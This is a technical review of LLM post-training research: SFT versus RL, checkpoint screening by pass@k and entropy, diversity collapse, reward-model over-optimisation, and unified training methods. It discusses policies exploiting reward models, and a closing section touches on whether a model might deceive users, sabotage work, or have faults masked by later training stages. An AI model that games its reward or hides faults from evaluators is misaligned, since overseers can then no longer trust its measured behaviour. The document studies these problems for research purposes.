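
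| Measure before RL | Llama, varying epochs and amount of data | Mistral, varying epochs and amount of data | Llama, varying the examples | Mistral, varying the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can be compared only between models trained on the same dataset, because it otherwise also reflects how far each dataset differs from the held-out examples. The correlations also come from small sets of models, such as 16 for Llama and 10 for Mistral in the comparisons of epochs and amount of data.

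Pass@k seems to be a less reliable predictor of performance after RL when the SFT method itself changes. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared many versions of the SFT loss on logic puzzles. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version with the best score before RL had the worst score after it. Ranking the methods by pass@k before RL did not always predict their order after RL either.

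### Screening checkpoints by entropy

Another possible warning sign is low entropy, which means that the model concentrates its probability on few options. For the next token, entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is zero if the model is certain, and 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if two tokens are equally likely. Measuring it takes one pass through the model for each prompt, whereas pass@64 requires at least 64 complete answers.

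Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for up to 5.8 epochs, then ran the same 400 steps of GRPO on five checkpoints. They measured entropy at the start of the response. The results are averages of three runs.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
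| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst starting point for RL. Pass@64 would hardly have helped in choosing a checkpoint, because it was between 90% and 93% for all five.

The proposed screen flags a checkpoint as risky if its entropy is below 0.18 nats. Aphale and Liu chose that cutoff using these same runs, and it performs unevenly even on them. On the averages above, only the 1.0-epoch checkpoint passes, but the 1.9-epoch checkpoint did best in a fuller evaluation after RL, with a pass@10 of 64.3%, compared with 59.7% for 1.0 epochs and 55.3% for 5.8. Entropy was also no better a predictor than pass@1. Its correlation with the best pass@10 was 0.69 and that of pass@1 was −0.75, so developers in this experiment could have done as well by preferring the checkpoint with the lowest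 pass@1.

Longer SFT did not cause this damage in a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its pass@1 before RL was 35–41%, far above the 8.3% threshold, and its pass@10 after RL was 84–88% at every depth tested.

Uninformative groups probably explain only part of the Qwen result. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint started with a pass rate of 18.7%, which would make about 19% of groups uninformative. By step 200 its pass rate had fallen to 2%, which would make 85% of them uninformative. A shortage of informative groups can explain why the model struggled to recover, but not why its pass rate initially fell. The 19% and 85% figures are estimates from test problems, not counts of the groups in training.

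Adding randomness did not solve the problem. Aphale and Liu tried label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to every token in the vocabulary. In a single run, this raised the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's pass@1 before RL to 60%, but its best pass@10 during RL was only 21.4%, the lowest in the study. They attribute this to the extra probability going to tokens regardless of whether they led to correct solutions, which raised entropy without giving RL more useful attempts.

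### SFT methods that leave room for RL

Zhang and colleagues attribute the misleading SFT scores to a mismatch between the demonstrations and what the model would write. Suppose a demonstration continues from token A to B and then C. If the model would almost never follow A with B and C, learning to write A may lead it somewhere it can't continue well. Their method, PEAR, gives such tokens less weight in the SFT loss. In one version, the weight of the token at position $t$ is

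$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the model that wrote the demonstration and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. If that model would continue from A to B and C with probability 0.72, and the model in training would do so with probability 0.072, then A has a weight of 0.1 when $\gamma = 1$.

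In the best case on logic puzzles, PEAR raised the score after RL from 13.1% to 38.3%. It uses the probability that the demonstration's source would write each token, a piece of provenance that the ordinary SFT loss ignores. Developers can estimate these probabilities with another model if the original model is unavailable, but a human contractor has none to record.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how far each update can move the model. A demonstrated token stops contributing to the update once training has made it over 28% more likely than it was under a recent copy of the model. That copy is also updated during training, so the model can still change a great deal over many steps.

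With Qwen2.5-7B, the proximal method scored slightly lower than ordinary SFT on mathematics before RL (47.0 against 48.0) and slightly higher after it (53.3 against 52.4). The effect on instruction-following was much larger. Ordinary SFT on mathematics reduced the model's score on IFEval, a test of whether responses obey explicit instructions, from 73.9 to 54.4, and the score was still 53.9 after RL on mathematics. With the proximal method, it was 73.0 after SFT and 73.7 after RL. In this case RL did not restore the instruction-following ability lost during ordinary SFT, probably because its reward covered only mathematics.

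### Where output diversity disappears

The OLMo 3 checkpoints show how much diversity each stage of a complete post-training recipe removes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the average distance between vectors. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage.

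| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity at SFT, falling to 38%. Instruct SFT started from that checkpoint and restored some diversity, but DPO then removed nearly all of the gain. The Instruct line appears to have lost more at SFT than at DPO only because it inherited the Think line's earlier loss.

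Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explain the difference. The demonstrations for Think came from two reasoning models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and only Instruct started from a model that had already been through SFT. A controlled test would train two copies of the same base model on the same kind of demonstrations, one using demonstrations from two sources and the other using demonstrations from many.

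Responses lost diversity in meaning more than in wording. Measures of vocabulary diversity stayed level or rose, while the average number of distinct meanings among 16 responses fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Making the Think models answer without reasoning first did not restore diversity, so the reasoning format was not suppressing it.

RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but was much less accurate. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, its variants scored 50–61% with one attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

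### When lost diversity matters

Training is meant to remove some diversity. For example, answers to the question about the South African president should become less varied if the model stops answering "Jacob Zuma". To separate this kind of improvement from other losses, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety had been errors. About 38% remained on another programming test, 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval.

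Variety among correct answers still has practical value. Voting, which means sampling 16 answers and taking the most common, can improve accuracy. On an algebra test, an RL-Zero model and a Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49% with one attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among its correct answers, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. But on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score because the most common answer was often the misconception.

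The loss is harder to justify when a question has several reasonable answers. On PRISM, which includes contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of the base model's diversity. The measure doesn't identify which views disappeared, if any. By another measure, Think's answers to PRISM questions still contradicted one another, which could mean the model presents several views or is inconsistent. For stories, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

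A checkpoint with these results may still be a good starting point for RL. With 16 attempts per problem, every model solved 94–97% of the GSM8K problems, however varied its answers were. The researchers also removed the reasoning before measuring diversity, so models with similar final answers may have reached them in different ways. RL with a correctness reward needs a mixture of successes and failures on the same prompt, so a developer choosing a checkpoint should check the pass rate on each prompt as well as the diversity of the answers.

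### Over-optimising a reward model

The handoff from reward model to RL has a different coverage problem. A reward model is trained on responses from particular models, but then scores responses from a policy that keeps changing. Even purely random errors in the scores cause problems, because RL favours responses whose scores are too high. Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If a response scores 4 points above average, its expected true quality is only 2 points above average, and error accounts for the other 2.

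Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of optimising a policy against an imperfect reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised policies against those imitations. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and then fell, a decline called over-optimisation.

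*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for the gold score as

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak is at a divergence of about 7.4, and by a divergence of about 55 the policy is no better than when it started.

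The same formula fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Removing the separate reward model therefore does not prevent over-optimisation. A simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clear law for its effect. Developers therefore cannot use those experiments to calculate how much more preference data they need to delay the decline.

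### Accurate judges that train worse policies

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still misrank answers from the policy it is training. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model that performed well on standard preference tests to compare new answers from two policies. Its rankings differed from human judges' rankings on 35–40% of the pairs. Some of that disagreement may come from inconsistency among people, since InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons. But removing the prompts on which the reward model and the human judges disagreed improved the RL results.

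Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied the problem in creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models of various sizes to judge pairs of stories, some by reasoning before giving a verdict and others by answering directly. They measured the judges' accuracy and the quality of the final policies against a larger, 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

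The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the direct judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight settings, the reference gave higher ratings to policies trained with the direct judges. Similarly, within a single judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

In one run with a trained reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose to 803 but fell to 501 by the end, below the 542 of a policy trained with the original, untrained judge. Both judges scored new responses from the policy throughout RL but stayed frozen, and the result shows that fresh responses alone do not keep a reward model accurate.

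The uncertainty ranges excluded zero for only five of the eight differences. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning may not explain the differences. The reference model answered directly, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the direct judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another AI model compare stories in two of the settings, it preferred those from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. The highest-rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line.

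### Keeping the reward model reliable

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels by having raters compare responses from the current policy, then update the reward model before continuing training. The studies reviewed earlier in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found large gains from collecting new pairs at each round. However, each round changed both the responses and the labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new labels. A clean test would sample the same new responses in two runs and update the reward model in only one.

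Refreshing labels is expensive if people provide them, so other remedies try to get more from the existing ones. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, deliberately discard information. Their reward model compresses each response into a representation $Z$ and learns to balance two aims:

$$\max\; I(Z;\text{preference}) - \lambda\, I(Z;\text{text})$$

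The first term keeps information that helps predict the rater's choice. The second removes other details of the text, which could become false clues to quality, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The objective cannot remove the raters' own biases, such as a taste for long answers, because the first term keeps whatever predicts their choices.

In this compressed representation, responses that exploited the reward model stood out from the SFT model's ordinary responses. The researchers found this pattern across four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to identify the exploitative responses. They therefore penalise a response during RL according to its distance from the SFT model's usual range. They also track the share of responses that fall far outside that range, which can help developers tell when to stop training.

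However, the method relies on the SFT model's coverage. A good response of a kind the SFT model never wrote could also look like an outlier, and exploitation that resembles the SFT model's habits, such as hedging, might not stand out.

### Coverage conditions for offline and online training

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a mathematical account of how much coverage different methods need. They say that a reference model covers a policy if no response is more than $C$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference model:

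$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage requires this for every possible policy, so the reference model must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. In the analysis, the reference model also generates the responses in the preference data.

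They prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage for a performance guarantee, while local coverage can be enough for online RL. In a simplified version of their argument, the reference model produces responses A and B half the time each and never produces C, and the best policy produces A 60% of the time and B 40%. Another policy produces A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. The ratio of A to B is 3 to 2 under both policies, and the data contain no comparisons with C, so the DPO loss is the same for both, even though the second policy produces an unjudged response half the time.

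Online RL would notice the difference because it samples from the policy. Once the policy wrote C, the KL penalty would apply, and here it would be infinite. If all the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the divergence of the best policy for that reward model is at most $2R'/\beta$. The policy then stays in a region where local coverage is enough. Its expected shortfall from the best policy is of the order of

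$$C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's responses. For DPO, the corresponding bound uses the global constant, which is at least as large and usually much larger.

Real language models give almost every response some probability, so the failure is rarely as complete as in the example. But a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a total probability of $10^{-100}$. A global constant that covers it is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The local constant can also become very large as the allowed divergence grows, which is consistent with over-optimisation in online RL. Local coverage makes a guarantee possible, but the reward model can still be inaccurate on some responses the policy might produce.

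The theory also helps explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. The lost probability must move to responses outside the dataset. This can help if the model has learned a pattern that points to better responses than any in the data, but with poor coverage the probability may move to worse ones.

Song and colleagues tested a compromise called HyPO. It trains on the fixed preference pairs with the DPO loss, but also samples new responses, which need no labels, to measure and penalise the policy's divergence. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49. Others had reported still better results on the task with full online RL.

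## Head-to-head trials of staged and unified training

When all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, RL has nothing to reinforce. A demonstration would help, but a staged pipeline uses demonstrations only during SFT, before RL begins. Many researchers have therefore merged the stages, and most have reported better results than with SFT followed by RL.

### Demonstrations inside the RL stage

Mixed-policy methods train a model on demonstrations and on its own responses in the same run. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compares five such methods with staged training. All five use the same 46,000 mathematics problems, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

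LUFFY puts one demonstration into each group of eight responses, and the model writes the other seven. Prefix-RFT gives the model the start of a demonstration and lets it write the rest. SRFT adds an SFT loss to the RL loss in every batch and adjusts the balance between them according to the model's entropy. ReLIFT alternates between RL and short rounds of SFT on problems the model could not solve. HPT uses SFT on problems where every attempt fails and GRPO on the rest.

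Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging SFT and RL*, take this switching further. Their method, DYPO, has the model attempt each problem several times, and the results determine the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if every attempt succeeds} \\ \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if every attempt fails} \\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

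$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$ is a DPO-style loss that treats a correct attempt as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fixed weights. For the failed problems, DYPO picks a demonstration at random from several teacher models to keep the student from copying one teacher's quirks. Zhu and colleagues report average gains over staged pipelines of 4.8% on reasoning tests and 13.3% on tests outside the training domain. These gains depend on how well the researchers trained the staged baseline, which was the weak point of the earlier comparisons.

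### Two bugs in the staged baseline

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. A batch of 64 demonstrations is often too big to process at once, so the software splits it into micro-batches. It computes a gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) for each one, adds the gradients and updates the model. To save GPU memory, developers can move the optimiser, which carries out the update, to the computer's main processor. From September 2024, DeepSpeed sent the optimiser only the first micro-batch's gradient in this setup. If the software split a batch into four, three quarters of the demonstrations had no effect on the model, and training continued without an error message.

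The other bug was that several training frameworks averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages, even though mini-batches contain different numbers of tokens. If one mini-batch contains 100 response tokens and another contains 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT in the affected software, fixing the two bugs separately and then together. The average score on six tests was 48.3 with both bugs, 49.1 with only the averaging bug fixed, 53.4 with only the optimiser bug fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. A separate framework without the optimiser bug gave 53.8. The mixed-policy methods ran in that framework, so the optimiser bug weakened only the SFT baselines. SRFT's baseline was weak because its learning rate was a tenth of what the other methods used.

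The table compares the corrected pipeline with the merged methods. "Other subjects" is an average over three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
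| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT and took results for the other merged methods from the original papers. LUFFY's developers had reported 50.1 on mathematics with Qwen, still well below the staged score. SRFT still leads by 2.6 points on other subjects.

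The gap is much larger for Llama, whose pre-training included little mathematical reasoning. After SFT, Llama began RL with about 60% of the maximum training reward, while LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. This is consistent with the arithmetic of uninformative groups, and a model learns slowly from one demonstration among seven failures.

The methods also differed in how many demonstrations they imitated, counting repeats. The staged pipeline made three passes over the 46,000 demonstrations, for a total of about 138,000. LUFFY used 64,000 over 500 steps of 128 problems each, and ReLIFT's SFT rounds used about 8,800. Some of the staged pipeline's advantage may therefore come from the greater amount of imitation rather than the order of training.

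Staged training can outperform LUFFY and ReLIFT with less compute, but it needs more compute than either to reach its best score. The staged version with 50 RL steps took about $3.6\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.7\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.8\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. Counted the same way, the full 500-step version would take roughly $14\times10^{19}$.

None of the merged methods started from a well-trained SFT checkpoint. Limozin and colleagues accept that a mixed stage could still help when training starts from one. The papers had presented their methods as replacements for SFT followed by RL, so they did not test this.

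### One likelihood objective for every stage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, extend the merger back to pre-training. Pre-training, midtraining and SFT already minimise the same loss on different text, so only RL needs translating. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the model's chance of answering prompt $x$ correctly. A short calculation gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{\text{correct } y} \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(x)}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

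The left side is the change in the model's parameters that most increases the log-probability of success. The right side is an ordinary SFT update that uses the model's own correct responses as demonstrations, each weighted by its share of the total probability of success. In practice, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and each correct one gets a weight of 16 divided by the number correct. If four are correct, each gets a weight of 4 and the other twelve get a weight of 0.

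Every kind of training data can now enter one loss. At time $t$, source $s$ supplies prompts from a distribution $\rho_{s,t}$ and responses from $\mu_{s,t}$, and it makes up a share $\lambda_{s,t}$ of the mixture:

$$q_t(x,y) = \sum_s \lambda_{s,t}\,\rho_{s,t}(x)\,\mu_{s,t}(y\mid x), \qquad \sum_s \lambda_{s,t} = 1$$

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; q_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_t}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

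Staged training is the special case in which one source has the whole share at any time. With the sources in the order pre-training, midtraining, SFT and RL, the shares $\lambda$ start at (1, 0, 0, 0) and jump at each stage boundary, first to (0, 1, 0, 0) and finally to (0, 0, 0, 1). A unified run could instead use (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.7) and change the shares gradually.

The translation is exact for some RL objectives but not all. Developers normally run PPO and GRPO with clipping and penalties that may not fit this form. The experiments also had no separate SFT stage, although one midtraining dataset closely resembled SFT data.

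### Results of unified likelihood training

In the first experiment, reported in October 2026, Song and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch to solve logic puzzles about who lives on which floor of a tower. The midtraining data consisted of about 796,000 worked solutions. Staged models finished pre-training, trained on the solutions and then went through RL. Unified models trained on the solutions, mixed with ordinary text, during the last fifth of pre-training and again on the solutions during RL.

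The best unified models were more accurate than the best staged model on puzzles of familiar size, on larger puzzles introduced during RL, and on 12-person puzzles that appeared in neither stage. The staged model scored 24.5%, 16.9% and 5.6% on these three tests. But the unified scores are the best of 25 mixtures and the staged scores are the best of six settings, with two RL runs each, so unified training had more chances to produce a high score.

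At equal total compute, staged training was more accurate at intermediate budgets, while unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest. On the 12-person puzzles, unified training did better in both accuracy and coverage (measured as pass@16) at almost every budget. The paper's main text and appendix conflict on which approach had better coverage on the other two tests.

Unified training preserved the ability to predict ordinary text far better than staged training did. The loss on ordinary text was 2.54 after pre-training alone and stayed at 2.54 with every unified mixture. In the staged model that did best after RL, it rose to 12.4 before RL began, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The lowest loss in any staged setting was 4.1. However, the staged models are a weak baseline for retention, because training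 a small model only on puzzles is an unusually harsh form of midtraining, and developers normally use much more varied data.

In the second, more realistic experiment, Song and colleagues put a 760-million-parameter model through ordinary pre-training and midtraining, then RL on mathematics problems. They also trained it on a further 240 million tokens of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning. In staged training, these additional tokens came before RL. In unified training, they were mixed into RL as a small share of the tokens.

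| Training | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@32 | Coding, pass@1 | Change in loss on held-out text | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.2% | 57.7% | 16.5% | 0 | 37.0% |
| Staged | 24.2% | 68.6% | 20.6% | +0.047 | 37.5% |
| RL only, no added text | 24.8% | 68.9% | 20.3% | +0.074 | 37.1% |
| Unified, 0.5% added text | 24.3% | 68.3% | 16.5% | −0.087 | 40.0% |
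| Unified, 5% added text | 23.9% | 69.7% | 15.9% | −0.147 | 40.8% |
| Unified, 2% falling to 0% by halfway | 24.8% | 68.5% | 18.9% | −0.063 | 40.1% |

Mathematics scores hardly differed. Unified training retained more general knowledge but lost most or all of the coding improvement that the other models gained from mathematical RL. Ending the mixing halfway through recovered part of that improvement. Surprisingly, removing the main code sources from the added text also helped, raising the coding score from 16.5% to 18.7% with a constant 0.5% mixture.

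A strong KL penalty limited forgetting but also limited improvement in mathematics, and no setting of the penalty matched mixing on mathematics and general knowledge together.

When all the models then went through the same RL on coding, those from unified training started behind the staged model but finished ahead of it. The model with 5% added text scored 25.0% and 32.7% on two coding tests, compared with 22.9% and 29.8% for the staged model.

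### Why the trials point in different directions

The two papers merge different parts of training. The mixed-policy methods move imitation into RL, so the model starts RL before it has learned to solve the problems. In the puzzle experiment, both unified models had already been trained on the solutions during pre-training, and the larger one had also been through full midtraining, so RL did not have to teach either model a skill from scratch.

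The trials also measure different things. Limozin and colleagues tested reasoning and knowledge after training on strong demonstrations, but did not measure how well the model still predicted ordinary text. The clearest advantage of unified training was in retention. The easiest result to compare is mathematics accuracy in the more realistic experiment, where the staged and unified models were about equal.

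In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested partly unified training by merging two SFT stages and keeping RL separate. They used 152,000 solutions with long reasoning and 421,000 short ones without it. They trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the short solutions and then the long ones, another on both together, and a third on only the long ones. All three copies then went through the same RLVR. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

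| SFT data | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Long solutions only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| Short solutions, then long | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| Both together | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Training on the short solutions first was worse than leaving them out, while mixing them in gave the best final result. The mixed model scored low before RL, so choosing a checkpoint by that score would have ruled it out. The low score was largely due to format, as the model sometimes skipped its reasoning or presented answers inconsistently, which RL soon corrected.

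Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting. On 100 of the short-solution problems from the training data, the mixed model scored 68.6% after RL and the sequential model 59.2%. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, because the 9-point gap on these problems is smaller than the 16-point gap on new ones. The mixed model may just be better at mathematics. They also tried only one mixing ratio.

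These trials suggest that developers should teach a model the basic skill before RL, and that keeping earlier kinds of data in the mixture can limit what the model forgets. The two recommendations are compatible, and a direct test of combining them would start from one well-trained SFT checkpoint, run RL with and without demonstrations mixed in, and measure both reasoning and retention.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

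The mergers so far use a program to check answers, so they leave the reward model out. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, dealt with the older pipeline, in which the reward model learns only from preference pairs. Demonstrations also contain evidence about what people want, but that evidence reaches the RL stage only through the SFT weights. Their method fits one reward to both kinds of data:

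$$\max_{\phi}\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\phi$, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and $w$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. A good reward must predict the raters' choices and lead to a policy likely to produce the demonstrations. With $w=0$, the problem splits into ordinary reward modelling followed by RL. In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward so that demonstrations score higher than the policy's own responses and chosen responses score higher than rejected ones.

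Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. Of 1,000 demonstrations, 600 give A, and raters prefer A in nine of ten comparisons. In the idealised version that Li and colleagues analyse, the staged pipeline multiplies the odds from the two sources. That gives $1.5\times 9 = 13.5$, so the ten comparisons raise the model's rate of answering A from 60% to 93%. The joint method pools the counts, $(600+9)/(1000+10)$, so its rate stays at about 60%.

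Pooling is more stable when the comparisons are few and noisy. It is not always better, because demonstrations show what people tend to write, while comparisons show which they prefer when they see both options. If contractors often write B out of habit but nearly everyone prefers A, the ten comparisons deserve more weight than their number alone would justify.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The resulting models scored higher on a separate reward model than those from the staged pipeline, and stayed closer to the starting model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method also beat the staged pipeline and DPO on a set of six standard benchmarks.

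### Why one stage undoes another

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, prove that each stage can damage the other's result. Their first theorem assumes that SFT has matched the distribution of the demonstrations exactly and that RL then finds the best policy for its reward. RL raises the SFT loss by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big] \;\ge\; 0$$

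Suppose the demonstrations give answers A and B equally often, A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and $\beta=1$. RL raises the probability of A from 50% to 73%, and the SFT loss rises from 0.69 to 0.81. $C$ is zero only if all the demonstrated responses to a prompt earn the same reward. The formula is also the KL divergence of the RL model from the SFT model, so the theorem means that a model that already matches its data perfectly can only match it less well after it changes.

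The second theorem covers SFT after RL. It assumes that RL has reached a peak of the reward, that moving away from this peak lowers the reward, and that SFT moves the model by at least some minimum amount. The reward must then fall, but this follows almost directly from the assumptions. Real RL runs usually stop short of a peak, and SFT on demonstrations better than the model's own answers could raise the reward.

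Niu and colleagues tested both orders of SFT and RL on Qwen3-0.6B, which had to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss jumped at once and ended above that of the original model. When SFT followed RL, the average reward dropped sharply. It finished at 0.343 (about 67% accuracy), below the original model's 0.385 (about 69%).

A higher SFT loss doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost a skill, since it may give correct answers in different words. In trials by Limozin and colleagues, RL after SFT raised mathematics scores. Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat SFT and RL as one joint problem. Merging them keeps both objectives active instead of letting the last one alone decide the outcome, but no single model can fully satisfy both if the demonstrations and the reward favour different responses.

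### Consequences for detecting misalignment

These trials measure task performance and retention, not whether a merged model is more or less likely than a staged one to deceive users or sabotage work. Li and colleagues come closest by scoring models on helpfulness, harmlessness and TruthfulQA, but high scores on these measures are weak evidence of honesty. In the puzzle experiment by Song and colleagues, the staged model that could no longer predict ordinary text scored 48.6% on TruthfulQA, up from 39.2% before puzzle training. To test how merging affects the detection of faults, a trial would have to put the same faulty data into a staged run and a merged run and compare how often testers find the fault.

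The optimiser bug shows that a stage boundary does not expose a fault by itself. The bug acted entirely within SFT, and researchers tested the checkpoint from that stage, but they took its low scores as evidence that SFT was a weak method. They also gave Llama simpler prompt instructions because it could not follow the full ones. With SFT working properly, Llama followed the full instructions easily. Limozin and colleagues confirmed the bug by repeating the same SFT in independent software and comparing the results. The separate SFT stage made that comparison easy, but only once there was a second checkpoint.

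## Behaviour measured at each checkpoint of open pipelines

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups compared checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, including the published Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 checkpoints. Their results seem at first to conflict on which stage matters most.

### Two arguments about stage boundaries

The case for stage boundaries is that they give inspectors fixed points to compare. Let $m(\theta)$ be a model's rate of misbehaviour on some test, and let $\theta_{k-1}$ and $\theta_k$ be the checkpoints before and after stage $k$. The stage then changed the behaviour by

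$$\Delta_k = m(\theta_k) - m(\theta_{k-1})$$

The model trained on one dataset with one objective between the two checkpoints, so developers can look there for the cause of a large $\Delta_k$. But $\Delta_k$ measures the stage's effect on that starting model, and the same stage might have a different effect elsewhere in the pipeline.

Measurements at stage boundaries can mislead because a stage that masks a fault without removing it has a negative $\Delta_k$, which looks like an improvement.

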